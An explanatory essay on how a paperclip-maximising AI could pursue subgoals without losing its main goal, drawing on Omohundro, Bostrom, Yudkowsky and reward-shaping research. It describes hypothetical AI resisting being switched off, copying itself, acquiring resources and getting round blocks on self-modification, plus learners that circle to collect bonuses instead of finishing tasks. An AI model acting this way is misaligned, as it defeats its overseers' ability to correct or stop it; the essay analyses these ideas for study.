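# How a maximising AI could pursue instrumental subgoals without losing its main goal

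## What is being asked of the maximiser?

A maximiser is a system that chooses the option it expects to yield the most of one fixed quantity. The best-known example is the paperclip maximiser, a hypothetical artificial intelligence whose only aim is for as many paperclips as possible to exist. The aim is deliberately silly. Nobody thinks paperclips have a hidden worth that a clever machine might come to appreciate, so we can ask what a very capable system would do to achieve a goal without also asking whether the goal is good.

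Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI safety, mentioned the paperclip case in a mailing-list post in March 2003, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom used it the same year in a paper on the ethics of advanced AI. Bostrom used it to illustrate how dangerous it would be to build a very powerful machine without knowing how to give it human values. He does not claim that the story itself will come true.

To make paperclips in great numbers, a maximiser would need steel, money to buy the steel, factories, and some knowledge of metallurgy and of the people who own the ore. Only paperclips count towards its goal, so it would have to put most of its effort, perhaps for decades, into getting these other things without ever starting to value them for their own sake. Decision theorists, planning researchers, philosophers and writers on AI alignment have each worked on part of the question of whether a system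 could do this.

### Terminal goals and subgoals

A terminal goal is what a system pursues for its own sake. A subgoal is a state that it pursues only because it expects that state to serve another goal. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a design study for a benevolent AI, uses the terms "supergoal" and "subgoal", while *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) uses "final goal" and "instrumental goal". Subgoals form chains. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, opening the car door serves getting into the car, which serves driving to work. Opening the door has no value of its own, so if the office closes for good, there is no longer any reason to do it.

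A maximiser compares its options by expected utility, which is the average worth of an option's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. For the paperclip maximiser, an outcome's worth is the number of paperclips it produces. It would choose a guaranteed delivery of wire for 600 clips over a gamble with a 50% chance of wire for 1,000 clips and a 50% chance of none, because the gamble averages 500 clips.

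### Omohundro's chess robot

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) opens with a chess-playing robot, which sounds even more harmless than a paperclip factory. Omohundro, a computer scientist, argued that without special precautions the robot would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety.

None of this is part of the robot's goal, but Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, explained how the goal leads to it. The robot's utility function, a rule that scores possible outcomes, rewards winning as many games as possible against good players. If someone unplugs the robot, it wins no more games, so that future scores very low and any action that makes it less likely scores well. Preventing the unplugging therefore becomes a subgoal, although no programmer wrote it in. Getting computing power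 to run the robot's algorithms also becomes a subgoal, as does getting money to buy chess books and pay tutors. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a conference talk, listed the basic resources as space, time, matter and free energy (energy that can do work, which for a chess computer is mostly electricity).

Omohundro (2016) thinks the argument is very easy to understand. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, he reduced the part about survival to a single conditional about chess and the off switch. He reported that his nine-year-old nephew could easily explain it to friends, though some adults in his audiences had stood up and shouted at him.

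Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) makes a more considered objection, that the algorithms we use for a particular problem have no meaning outside the search space we defined them over. A chess program searches through positions on a board. With more computing power it will search more positions, but it will never arrive at a plan about wall sockets, because its goal does not apply to anything a wall socket could affect. This seems right about ordinary chess engines, but it does not apply to the robot Omohundro has in mind, since he defines an intelligent system as one that takes the actions in the world most likely to accomplish its goal. The objection does show how much he has assumed, because only a system whose model of the world includes itself, its power supply and the people nearby could form the subgoal of staying switched on. The paperclip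 maximiser must have such a model too, or it would not be capable enough to raise the problem.

### Two demands

The first demand is that the system generate subgoals nobody gave it. Its designers could not supply a complete list, because the useful subgoals depend on circumstances they cannot foresee. In practice, the system also could not avoid the need for subgoals by working out every consequence of every action. Yudkowsky points to Deep Blue, IBM's chess program, which relied on brute-force search but still scored positions partly by counting pieces. Even at a billion moves a second, it could not have followed every position to a known win or loss. Pieces have no value in chess apart from winning, but the program needed a more immediate goal to guide its choices. A paperclip maximiser would have to deal with the whole world instead of a chessboard, and it is fair to doubt, as the systems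 theorist Francis Heylighen does, whether it could find the right subgoals without endless search.

The second demand is that the system keep those subgoals subordinate to its main goal. It should pursue steel only as far as steel leads to paperclips, and stop when doing something else would lead to more paperclips. A system can meet either demand without meeting the other.

Two well-known theses in the philosophy of AI bear on these demands, and Bostrom gave both their current names. The orthogonality thesis is the claim that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence, Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and means-end reasoning. The thesis bears on the second demand because, if it is true, becoming very good at inventing means does not by itself force a system to give up a final goal as simple as making paperclips.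 Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, conclude that such a system would use its intelligence to achieve its goal and would not decide that the goal was pointless.

That moral goes a little further than the orthogonality thesis, which is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. Bostrom says in a footnote that it might still be hard in practice to give a superintelligent system a chosen goal. He also makes an exception for minds that can modify themselves, since one with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. So even if a maximiser is possible, a particular system that starts as one might not remain one.

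Instrumental convergence is the claim that very different final goals give reason to pursue the same subgoals. The subgoals Bostrom lists are self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better cognition, better technology and more resources. The thesis bears mainly on the first demand, because it predicts what a capable system would come up with on its own. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) restates the thesis as the claim that we could know nothing about an agent's final goals and still predict some of its instrumental ones, provided that the agent is minimally rational about means.

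Yudkowsky points out that a subgoal's usefulness for many goals gives it no special power inside any one goal system. If the maximiser's own destruction would lead to more paperclips, its usual reason to survive no longer applies. Bostrom objects to "drives", Omohundro's word for convergent subgoals, because it suggests that they tend to take over. A drive in the psychological sense is a tug that willpower may or may not resist. Filing a tax return is a convergent subgoal for people in modern societies, but hardly anyone feels a drive to do it.

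### Four kinds of diversion

Diversion is any case in which pursuing a subgoal makes the system serve its terminal goal worse than it could have, given what it knew. A system that fails only because of a false belief has not been diverted. Yudkowsky, for example, imagines a mind that wants a wet sponge, believes that fire makes sponges wet, and so sets the sponge on fire. Similarly, a paperclip maximiser that buys an iron mine on good evidence and finds it empty has been unlucky, not diverted.

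The simplest diversion is a subgoal that does not help the main goal. Suppose the maximiser's own records show that its factories are idle because they lack wire, and it responds by building another factory. More factories have usually meant more paperclips, and the system has kept following that rule though it had the information to see that the rule fails here.

A maximiser can also pursue a useful subgoal for too long. For example, it may need wire to make paperclips, but keep buying it until it has more than its machines could bend before the wire rusts. From outside, this sort of excess can be hard to tell from diligence. Bostrom describes an agent whose goal is to make just 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it repeatedly checks that they meet the specification, and it keeps acquiring resources so that it can run more checks. Checking is the best thing for that agent to do, even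 if it looks obsessive, as long as no other action has a higher expected utility, because each check adds a little to the probability that the goal has been met. For a system whose goal is to have ever more paperclips, the same checks would soon become a diversion, because they would use up time and steel that could go into the next clip.

In goal displacement, the system starts to pursue for its own sake something it once pursued only as a means. For example, the maximiser might successfully trade currency to pay for steel. Years later, it might close its paperclip plants because the capital earns more elsewhere, with no plan to ever turn the money into paperclips. *Subgoal Stomp*, a wiki page on GreaterWrong, gives the human example of someone who sets out to get rich in order to live better and becomes a workaholic who cares only about money.

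The page equates goal displacement with "subgoal stomp", but Yudkowsky, who introduced the term in 2001, used it more broadly. In his usage, a subgoal stomps on a supergoal when pursuing the subgoal damages the supergoal, even if the supergoal stays in place throughout. One of his examples is putting on your shoes before your socks. Another is the "Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe", in which someone asks an AI to prove the hypothesis and it converts the solar system into computing hardware, killing everyone, including the person who asked. One explanation he offers is that the AI did not look far enough ahead to notice the conflict. In that case no means has become an end, so goal displacement is at most one kind of subgoal stomp.

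GreaterWrong also uses the same name for a designer's error, in which the designer gives the AI a terminal goal that was only a means to the designer's own ends. An AI built to maximise smiles might cover the solar system with tiny smiley faces. Omohundro describes a similar case, a chess robot whose utility function refers to the register where it stores its number of wins, so it can increase the number without playing chess. These are serious failures but not diversions, because the system is still pursuing the terminal goal it was given, even though that goal was the wrong one.

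The remaining kind of diversion is that the maximiser reflects on its terminal goal and revises it. Suppose it studies ethics and psychology to bargain better with its suppliers, applies what it learns to itself, concludes that a universe full of paperclips is not worth having, and turns to something else. By the standard of its original goal, the study has backfired, because it was meant to produce more paperclips and has led to fewer. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon have argued for this possibility on the ground that a system able to question its plans should be able to question its terminal goal too. Not every change of goal would count as a diversion. Everitt and colleagues mention an agent that alters its goals so that it will always honour contracts, because others will then make deals with it. If the deals gain more paperclips than honouring the contracts loses,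 the change serves the original goal.

These failures differ most clearly in whether the system has a reason to correct itself. A system that buys too much wire still has paperclips as its goal, so it has a reason to stop once it notices the waste. After displacement or revision, it no longer has that reason, because it now judges its conduct by the new goal, by which there is nothing to correct.

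### Why the demands seem to pull apart

A maximiser has to keep at least its main goal fixed while changing its subgoals freely. It must be able to treat almost any state of the world as a possible subgoal, adopt it when it predicts that doing so will serve the main goal, and drop it when that prediction changes. Subgoals, Yudkowsky writes, "can thus twinkle and shift as easily as reality itself".

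It is easy to build a system that only has to keep its goal fixed. The thermostat in Yudkowsky's introduction to goal systems turns on the air conditioning at 74 degrees and the heating at 72, and it will never drift from its purpose because it has no subgoals to drift towards. People, by contrast, are very inventive about means, and Bostrom observes that they often seem happy to let their final goals change. Someone deciding to have a child may predict that they will come to value the child for its own sake, though they do not particularly value it yet. If humans are a guide, an agent that is good at finding new means will also hold its final goals somewhat loosely.

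Humans may be a poor guide to how a maximising AI would handle its subgoals. Bostrom warns at length against reading human motivation into machines, and Yudkowsky thinks the human goal system is too tangled for anyone to point to a single level where its supergoals sit. An engineered system might keep the levels separate, with subgoals that change freely and a terminal goal that does not. Both describe this arrangement, and it involves no contradiction, because Bostrom says his argument that an agent has reason to prevent changes to its goals applies only to final goals.

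It is uncertain whether the separation between subgoals and the main goal would last in a system clever enough to need it. Deciding whether steel is worth buying seems to take much the same reasoning as deciding whether paperclips are worth making. Walling off the main goal may not help either. Omohundro considers ways to stop a system from rewriting itself, such as denying it access to its own code or making it feel revulsion at self-modification, and predicts that an intelligent system would try to get around each one if rewriting itself served its goals. On his account, the real protection is that a system's present goal will usually give it reason to leave that goal alone. But this requires the system to know what its goal is, and he allows that designers may at first leave the goal implicit in a complicated algorithm. The system would then have to work out what goal it had been pursuing,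 and a subtle mistake could spoil everything it did afterwards, judged by the original goal.

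## Why would a subgoal not divert an ideal maximiser?

An ideal maximiser knows exactly what its goal is and can work out what to expect from every action open to it. No real system is like this, but the ideal case makes it easiest to see that a subgoal has no value of its own. A paperclip maximiser, for example, values steel only for the paperclips it expects to make from it.

### The expected-utility formula

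To choose by expected utility, a system needs a list of possible actions, a list of possible outcomes, a utility function *U* that gives each outcome a number, and the probability of each outcome given each action. The expected utility of an action *a* is then

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*), summed over every possible outcome *o*.

This is the same weighted average used to choose between a guaranteed delivery of wire and a gamble. The system calculates it for every action and takes the action with the highest average.

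*Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (Yudkowsky, 2007) illustrates the formula with a man deciding whether to give penicillin to his sister, who has pneumonia. Her survival has a utility of 1 and her death a utility of 0. Her chance of surviving is 0.9 with penicillin and 0.3 without it, so those are also the expected utilities, and he should give her the penicillin. Penicillin isn't in the utility function and affects the choice only through the probabilities. If he came to believe that penicillin causes pneumonia, he would have no reason to inject it, though he would care about his sister as much as before.

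For the paperclip maximiser, U(*o*) is the number of clips in outcome *o*. The function has no term for steel, money or the system's own survival. Two outcomes with the same number of clips have the same utility, even if in one of them the system also owns every steelworks on Earth.

An ideal maximiser is never diverted, almost by definition, because it follows the formula exactly and so always takes the option with the highest expected number of clips, given what it knows. It is harder to see how such a system can have subgoals at all, since the formula links each action directly to its final outcomes.

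Utility belongs to outcomes, and expected utility belongs to actions. Yudkowsky treats them as different types, like whole numbers and decimals in a programming language that never converts one into the other. Buying steel has an expected utility, but steel itself has no utility. For the subgoal to displace the main goal, the system would have to copy the expected utility of buying steel into its utility function as the utility of steel, and no step in the formula does that. People easily make this mistake in conversation, perhaps because English uses "want" both for outcomes and for the actions that lead to them, as when we "want" to save a sister's life and "want" to give her penicillin.

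An ideal maximiser will forgo something it values for its own sake if getting it would lead to a worse outcome overall. Yudkowsky says he would withhold the penicillin if his sister's recovery would cause a black hole to swallow the Earth, though he still values her life as an end. An outcome in the formula includes everything that happens, so her recovery and the end of the Earth are parts of a single outcome, which gets a single (very low) utility. In the same way, the paperclip maximiser would decline to make a clip today if it could use the wire to repair a machine and get ten more clips tomorrow, because its goal is the total number of clips.

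### Working backwards from the clips

Subgoals come back once we divide a plan into steps. The Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, gives a value to every state the system might pass through on the way. For the paperclip maximiser, the value V(*s*) of a state *s* is the number of clips it can expect to make from then on, provided that it always chooses as well as it can:

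V(*s*) = the maximum over actions *a* of Σ P(*s′* | *s*, *a*) × [*r*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) + V(*s′*)], summed over every possible next state *s′*.

Here *r* is the number of clips made during the step. To value a state, the system considers each action it could take there. For each state the action might lead to, it adds the clips made on the way to the clips it can expect afterwards, then multiplies the sum by the probability of ending up in that state. It adds up these results for each action, and the highest total is the value of the present state. *3.8 Optimal Value Functions*, a set of notes on reinforcement learning (the branch of AI in which systems learn from rewards), describes the equation as a consistency condition, because each state's value has to agree with the values of the states it can lead to.

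If the work has to end at some point, the system can calculate values backwards from there. Any state after the end has a value of zero, since no more clips are coming. The system can then value the states one step before the end, then two steps before, and so on back to the present. All the value in this calculation comes from *r*, which counts only clips. Buying wire makes no clips, so the value of having wire comes entirely from the clips made later.

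Suppose the maximiser has a fixed budget. It can spend all of it on wire and bend the wire into 1,000 clips for certain. Or it can first build a machine that has a 0.8 chance of working, and spend what is left on wire. It will then make 1,500 clips if the machine works and 400 if it does not.

Working backwards, the system values having a working machine at 1,500 clips and having a broken one at 400. Building the machine is therefore worth 0.8 × 1,500 + 0.2 × 400 = 1,280 clips, while buying wire straight away is worth 1,000. So the system builds the machine, and getting it to work becomes a subgoal, even though its goal doesn't include machines.

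Suppose the system could test the parts first and raise the machine's chance of working from 0.8 to 0.9. Building would then yield an expected 0.9 × 1,500 + 0.1 × 400 = 1,390 clips, 110 more than without the tests. The system should run the tests if they use up wire that would have made 90 clips, but if that wire would have made 150, it should skip them and accept a one-in-five chance that the machine will fail. A system that had come to value working machines for their own sake might well run the tests even in the second case.

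The value of a ten-percentage-point gain in reliability depends on how reliable the machine already is, so it is not always 110 clips. Raising the chance that the machine works from 0.4 to 0.5 would be worth nothing, because building would then yield 950 expected clips instead of 840, and the system would still do better to spend everything on wire. It should build the machine only if the chance of success is above about 0.55.

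Now suppose the system learns that the machine is so wasteful that it would yield only 400 clips even if it worked. Building is then worth 400 clips whether or not the machine works, so getting it to work is no longer worth anything. The system immediately switches to buying wire, because it has no attachment to the machine to overcome. Any money it has already spent on parts makes no difference either, since that money is gone whichever option it chooses. The parts matter only if selling them would pay for more wire.

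Yudkowsky did the same kind of calculation in 2001 with arbitrary numbers. Taking a step A is worth 23.75 and not taking it is worth 8.94, so A's net worth is 14.81. Some earlier event has an 83% chance of leading to A, so, other things being equal, that event is worth 83% of A's net worth, or 12.29. When A's prospects get worse and its net worth drops to 10.06, the earlier event's worth drops to 8.35. In the machine example, the net worth of a working machine is 1,100 clips (1,500 minus 400), so raising the chance of having one by 10 percentage points is worth 110 clips.

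### Subgoals as beliefs

*Creating Friendly AI* turns this way of calculating into a design, which Yudkowsky calls a "cleanly causal goal system". We can view such a system as containing only supergoals, beliefs and decisions. A subgoal is a belief that one event will lead to another, and something's desirability is just its "leads-to-supergoal-ness". Yudkowsky meant the design for an AI whose only supergoal was benevolence, but it would work the same way if the supergoal were to make paperclips.

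A cleanly causal system has no separate drive for money that could grow over the years and displace the goal of making paperclips, so the main goal never has to override a subgoal. If getting more money would mean fewer paperclips, getting it is not desirable.

Yudkowsky compares this with an associative goal system, in which desirability spreads from a thing to whatever the system associates with it. If such a system's goal is loud noises and it has observed lightning along with thunder, it comes to value flashes too, and flashes its monitor on and off even though this makes no noise. A cleanly causal system might also flash its monitor, but only to test whether flashes cause noise. In Yudkowsky's calculation, it starts out 80% confident that they do. After two silent flashes its confidence falls to about 1%, and a third flash is no longer worth even the small effort of trying.

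A cleanly causal system can still pursue a subgoal through many failures without valuing it for its own sake. Curiosity, for example, often leads nowhere, but Yudkowsky argues that the system will keep exploring if it knows in advance that exploring usually fails. Suppose its programmers tell it that one attempt in a thousand leads to a very valuable discovery, and it is 98% confident that they are right. After 416 failures in a row, it is still 97% confident, and after 1,694 it is 90% confident. It takes 8,483 failures to bring its confidence down to 1%. An observer who watched the first thousand attempts could easily conclude that the system explored for its own sake, but unlike a system that did, it would eventually stop after enough failures.

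### When desirability should not pass down a chain

If steel leads to paperclips and a certain dealer leads to steel, the maximiser should usually go to the dealer. Yudkowsky warns that this inference can fail. The dealer may normally lead to steel, and steel may normally lead to paperclips, while the dealer never leads to paperclips. In that case steel inherits desirability from paperclips, but the dealer should inherit none from steel.

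Say that this dealer is the cheapest in town and delivers 90% of the orders he takes, and that 90% of all steel deliveries end up as paperclips. Multiplying the two figures suggests that an order from him has an 81% chance of leading to clips. But his steel is too brittle to bend, so the true chance is zero. The system should have multiplied the chance that he delivers by the chance that *his* steel becomes clips:

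P(clips | this dealer) = P(steel | this dealer) × P(clips | steel from this dealer).

This assumes that no clips are made if the order never arrives. Replacing the last term with the figure for steel in general is safe only if the steel's source doesn't affect the number of clips.

The Bellman equation avoids this error because its states must include everything that matters for the future. A warehouse full of brittle steel and a warehouse full of good steel are different states, with different values. Yudkowsky's A, B and C are descriptions that each cover many cases, some of which will be exceptions. A planner that thinks in descriptions like "having steel" therefore has to notice when a case is an exception. Yudkowsky expects a smart reasoner to avoid the false prediction or correct it quickly.

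*Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* describes a case where achieving a subgoal could defeat the main goal. You want chocolate, so you want to drive to the supermarket, so you want to get into your car. Ripping the door off with a steam shovel would get you in, but you wouldn't do it, because you might not be able to drive the car afterwards. Yudkowsky calls instrumental value a "leaky abstraction", a programmer's term for a simplification that sometimes fails to hide the details it was meant to hide. Most ways of getting into a car leave you able to drive it, so you can usually aim just at getting in. When a proposed way is unusual, the planner has to set the subgoal aside and work out the expected utility of the whole action.

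### Buying a plane ticket without a drive to buy tickets

Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an online encyclopedia article, argues that a system could reliably get resources without valuing them at all for their own sake. It parodies the reasoning that makes this hard to believe. In its parody, everyone on a plane must enjoy buying tickets, because no one can board without buying one, so a passenger who is offered another ticket will probably take it.

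A traveller buys a ticket because they want to get somewhere and expect the ticket to get them there. Someone with a drive to buy tickets for their own sake would buy them even with nowhere to go. A chess program that usually protects its pawns needs no special concern for them either. It protects them because doing so usually makes checkmate more likely, and it will sacrifice one when that makes checkmate more likely.

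According to Yudkowsky, some people reasoning about evolution mistakenly think that a creature that cared only about spreading its genes would starve unless it also valued eating for its own sake. By that reasoning, people couldn't get into their cars unless they valued opening car doors for its own sake.

Adding a drive could also do harm. A designer who worries that the maximiser will neglect its supplies might rewrite its utility function to give one point for every clip and two points for every length of wire in store. If each length makes one clip, the system now loses a point whenever it turns wire into a clip, so it will fill its warehouses with wire and make no clips. A smaller bonus would do less damage, but no bonus could raise the expected number of clips, because the system was already choosing the option with the highest expected number.

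The maximiser won't necessarily want everything that would help, because a subgoal has to be better than the alternatives, as the machine had to be better than buying wire. Arbital gives the example of paying $20,000 for a ticket to San Francisco. That is more useful for getting there than doing nothing, but you would rather pay someone else $400.

The plane-ticket argument shows that a maximiser can do without such drives, but it does not show that the systems people build will lack them. Arbital acknowledges that some ways of developing AI might produce separate drives, as natural selection did in humans. Curiosity helped our ancestors survive and have children, but we are curious whether or not it helps us do either.

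### What the result assumes

The ideal maximiser is safe from diversion only if its terminal goal stays fixed. *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* says that instrumental values depend strictly on factual beliefs "given a fixed utility function". If something replaced paperclips with staples in that function, the system would recalculate the value of every state and pursue staples just as single-mindedly. Valuing subgoals only for what they cause keeps them subordinate to the current terminal goal, but doesn't protect that goal from change.

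Yudkowsky's study lists preserving the current supergoals among the subgoals that a benevolent AI should avoid, since its programmers might have got the supergoals wrong. In *Creating Friendly AI*, a wiki summary of the study, Alex_Altair explains that an AI that took its supergoals to be correct by definition would see any change to them as conflicting with them. Yudkowsky proposed that the AI instead treat its supergoals as hypotheses about what benevolence is, which it could revise. That might suit a benevolent AI, but a paperclip maximiser that revised its goal this way would no longer be a paperclip maximiser.

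The result also assumes that the system has computed all the consequences of all its options. When a plan has several steps, the simple formula has to treat each whole sequence of steps as a single action. With ten choices at each of twenty steps, there are 10²⁰ sequences to compare. Yudkowsky describes subgoals as "cached intermediate states", values that a system stores to avoid recomputing everything each time. He says a system with enough computing power could do without them. A real maximiser would need them, and it might act on a stored value that was out of date.

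Finally, a single reasoner has to make the whole decision. In the machine example, one system used the budget, the price of wire and the chance that the machine would work to compare all its options by how many clips each could be expected to produce. A purchasing department told to get as much wire as possible would not know what else the money could buy, so it could not tell when to stop.

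## What goes wrong when subgoals are pursued separately?

An ideal maximiser would have no separate part for acquiring resources, because it would make every decision as a whole, but a real one would not have enough computing power to work that way.

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (Dietterich, 2000) explains why splitting a task into subtasks helps. Basic planning and reinforcement learning methods treat a problem as one huge, flat search space, with long paths from the start to the goal. Information about a reward has to travel back along the path before the system can tell what an early step is worth, so longer paths take longer to learn. Subtasks shorten the paths, and in classical planning they can exponentially reduce the computation needed to find a good plan. If the system can split a twenty-step plan with 10²⁰ possible sequences into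 four stretches of five steps and solve each on its own, it has only 4 × 10⁵, or 400,000, sequences to compare. Solving each stretch without considering the others makes the search smaller, but it also causes the harm.

### The bicycle that went in circles

The simplest way to make a system pursue a subgoal is to reward it for reaching that subgoal. Reinforcement learning researchers call this reward shaping, a term they took from psychology. Skinner found that he had to reward any movement towards a lever to train a rat to push it, because the rat might otherwise take far too long to push it by chance. A learning program has the same difficulty when its only reward comes at the end of a long task, so designers add smaller rewards for signs of progress.

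*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) describes training a program to keep a simulated bicycle upright and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded the program for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. They report, in a passage quoted in Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), that the program rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. It earned rewards for roughly half of each circle, when it was getting closer to the goal, and was not punished for the other half.

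Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues, in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, reproduced the trap on a 20-by-20 grid. The learner started in the top left corner, the goal was in the bottom right, and every move right or down earned a bonus. Over 100 attempts, repeated in 50 separate runs, the learner got worse at reaching the goal because it had learned to go in circles collecting bonuses. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives another example: a soccer-playing agent rewarded for touching the ball might learn to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win.

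A bonus can do this even if it is much smaller than the final reward. Suppose a learner has a discount of 0.9, which means that a reward counts for 0.9 of its size if it comes one step later, 0.81 if it comes two steps later, and so on. Its next step takes it to a checkpoint that pays 0.3 on every visit. The step after that could take it to the goal, which pays 1 and ends the task. Going straight on is worth 0.3 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.2. But the learner could also step off the checkpoint and back on for ever, collecting the bonus every second step:

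0.3 + 0.3 × 0.81 + 0.3 × 0.81² + … = 0.3 / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 1.58.

The best policy (the rule for what to do in each state) is therefore never to reach the goal. In this example, any bonus above about 0.21 has the same effect. A more far-sighted learner falls into this trap more easily. With a discount of 0.99, which gives more weight to the distant future, any bonus above about 0.02 would be enough.

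Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, did a similar calculation for a learner that had to cross a small grid with an obstacle. If the learner got a bonus for every move that brought it closer to the goal and no penalty for moving away, shuttling between two neighbouring squares would yield a reward of about 2.0, while reaching the goal yielded at most 1. They trained 20 learners with a bonus of this kind, and none learned the task.

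None of these learners was diverted from its own goal, since each was trying to maximise its reward, which included the bonuses. The designers had made the mistake when they chose the bonuses. A maximiser that used bonuses to train one of its own parts could make the same mistake. For example, if it gave its purchasing department a bonus for buying wire, the department might learn to buy wire, sell it, and buy it again.

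### Extra rewards that cancel

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of extra reward that avoids the trap. The designer gives each state *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, which is higher for more promising states. For a move from state *s* to state *s′*, the learner gets the extra reward

F(*s*, *s′*) = γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*),

where γ is the discount. Moving to a more promising state usually earns a bonus, and moving back again costs about as much. The theorem is that extra rewards of this form never change which policy is best.

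The proof is to add up the extra rewards along a path. Suppose the learner goes from *s*₀ to *s*₁, *s*₂ and *s*₃. With each step discounted, the extra rewards come to

[γΦ(*s*₁) − Φ(*s*₀)] + γ[γΦ(*s*₂) − Φ(*s*₁)] + γ²[γΦ(*s*₃) − Φ(*s*₂)].

The first bracket adds γΦ(*s*₁) and the second takes it away. The second adds γ²Φ(*s*₂) and the third takes it away. Only γ³Φ(*s*₃) − Φ(*s*₀) is left. However long the path is, everything between its two ends cancels in the same way, so a path of *T* steps yields

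γᵀΦ(*s*_T) − Φ(*s*₀).

If the task ends, the designer sets the potential of every final state to zero, and the total is −Φ(*s*₀). If the task goes on forever, γᵀ shrinks towards zero, so the total approaches the same value if the potentials are bounded. This value depends only on where the learner started, so every policy's expected reward from that state shifts by the same amount and their ranking stays the same.

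We can fix the checkpoint bonus by giving the checkpoint a potential of 0.3 and every other state a potential of zero. Arriving at the checkpoint then adds 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 to the reward. Leaving subtracts 0.3, which is discounted to 0.27 at the time of arrival because it comes one step later. The learner therefore gains nothing by going back and forth, however often it does so, and going on to the goal is still worth 0.9, as it was before the bonus was added.

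The proof works for every policy, not only the best one. If a policy falls short of the best by a certain amount with the extra rewards, it falls short by the same amount without them. Klassen points out that near-optimal policies therefore stay near-optimal, which matters because real learners rarely find the best policy.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other kind of added reward may make a worse policy score highest unless the designer knows something more about the task. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) strengthens this result (MDPs, or Markov decision processes, are the standard mathematical model of such tasks). It shows that no other form of added reward provides the guarantee, even if the guarantee has to hold for only a much smaller range of ways the world might respond to the learner's actions.

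A plain bonus can be fairly harmless in some tasks. Harutyunyan and colleagues also tried giving a learner that had to balance a pole on a moving cart a bonus for moving the cart in the direction the pole was leaning. This learner did less badly than the one on the grid, because repeating the same motions for ever is fine if the aim is to keep the pole up for as long as possible. But holding the pole perfectly upright, one of the best policies in the original task, would earn no bonuses and so would no longer count as best.

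### The price of a useful potential

The theorem guarantees that the extra rewards preserve the ranking of policies, but not that they help. For instance, if every state had the same potential, the extra rewards would give the learner no guidance.

According to Klassen, an especially good choice is to set each state's potential to its true value under the best policy, the V(*s*) of the Bellman equation. The learner would then only have to look one step ahead, because the extra reward would already account for everything later. But a designer who knew all these values would have solved the task already.

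In practice, the designer has to guess the potential. In one experiment by Ng and colleagues, the learner had to pick up four numbered flags on a grid in order and then go to a final square. The potential rose with each flag by a fifth of the estimated number of steps to the final square. This rewarded the learner for reaching subgoals, but the learner could not gain reward from it by going in circles.

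Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* shows that a learner given such rewards makes the same updates throughout learning as one that gets no extra rewards but starts with value estimates based on Φ, provided both have the same experience. So a potential is a first guess at how much each state is worth, and the learner can correct it through experience. This is close to Yudkowsky's idea that a subgoal is a belief about what leads to the main goal. A plain bonus works more like a second goal, which the learner won't correct however much experience it gets.

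A bad first guess can still do harm. Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested two potentials in a 9-by-9 grid, where a line of lava with a single gap lay between the learner and the goal. The learner could see only a small area around itself. One potential used the straight-line distance to the goal, and the other the length of the shortest open path. With the shortest-path potential, the learner learned faster than with no extra rewards. The straight-line potential made no clear difference to its speed and led to more than twice as many deaths in the lava early in training.

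The deaths are a side effect of the rule that final states have a potential of zero. In this experiment all other states had negative potentials, so falling into the lava raised the potential and earned an immediate bonus. Halfway to the goal, a step into the lava earned about 0.5, while the best step towards the goal earned about 0.12. Dying was never the best policy, because reaching the goal earned the same total of extra rewards plus the task's own reward. But the learner discovered this only after some deaths. A maximiser that learned by acting in the real world would suffer the consequences of mistakes like these, even if its final policy was perfect.

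The shortest-path potential also needs a map of the obstacles, so whoever supplies the potential has to do much of the work in advance. Even with this potential, some learners got stuck in loops and never learned the task when a wall replaced the lava and their view was narrower. The suspected cause was a small bonus that the learner got at every step, even for standing still, but removing it did not solve the problem.

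Some kinds of knowledge are also awkward to express as potentials. Harutyunyan and colleagues imagine an expert who knows that a certain action is good in two different states, and so gives it a potential of 1 in both. If the first state leads to the second, the two potentials cancel and the learner gets no extra reward for the action. The researchers instead have the learner work out a suitable potential from the expert's advice while it learns the task. On the 20-by-20 grid, it learned much faster than a learner without advice.

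### The nearest door

A designer can turn each subgoal into a separate subtask instead of adding a reward for it, an approach called hierarchical reinforcement learning. In the option method of Sutton, Precup and Singh, at least in the simple form that Dietterich describes, the programmer supplies a complete routine for each subtask and the system learns when to run each one. The system provably finds the best way of combining the routines, but if they are badly chosen, even the best combination may be poor. If the system can also choose individual actions, it will eventually find the best policy overall, but the routines may not speed up learning and may even slow it down.

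Dietterich's own method, MAXQ, lets the system learn how to carry out the subtasks as well. The programmer specifies when each subtask ends and can score the different states in which it might end. The system splits the value of a plan into the value of carrying out the current subtask and the value of completing the larger task afterwards. In one of Dietterich's examples, a taxi is one move away from a passenger. The taxi loses 2 points fetching the passenger (one for the move and one for the pick-up). It then loses 8 points making the delivery and gains 20 for completing it, so the rest of the job is worth 12. The whole plan is worth −2 + 12 = 10. The system takes account of the 12 when choosing among subtasks, but not when choosing actions within the subtask of fetching the passenger.

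This separation makes the subtasks easy to learn and reuse. For example, routes across town don't depend on what a vehicle is carrying, so the system can learn to navigate once and ignore the cargo. But separating them can also leave out something that matters.

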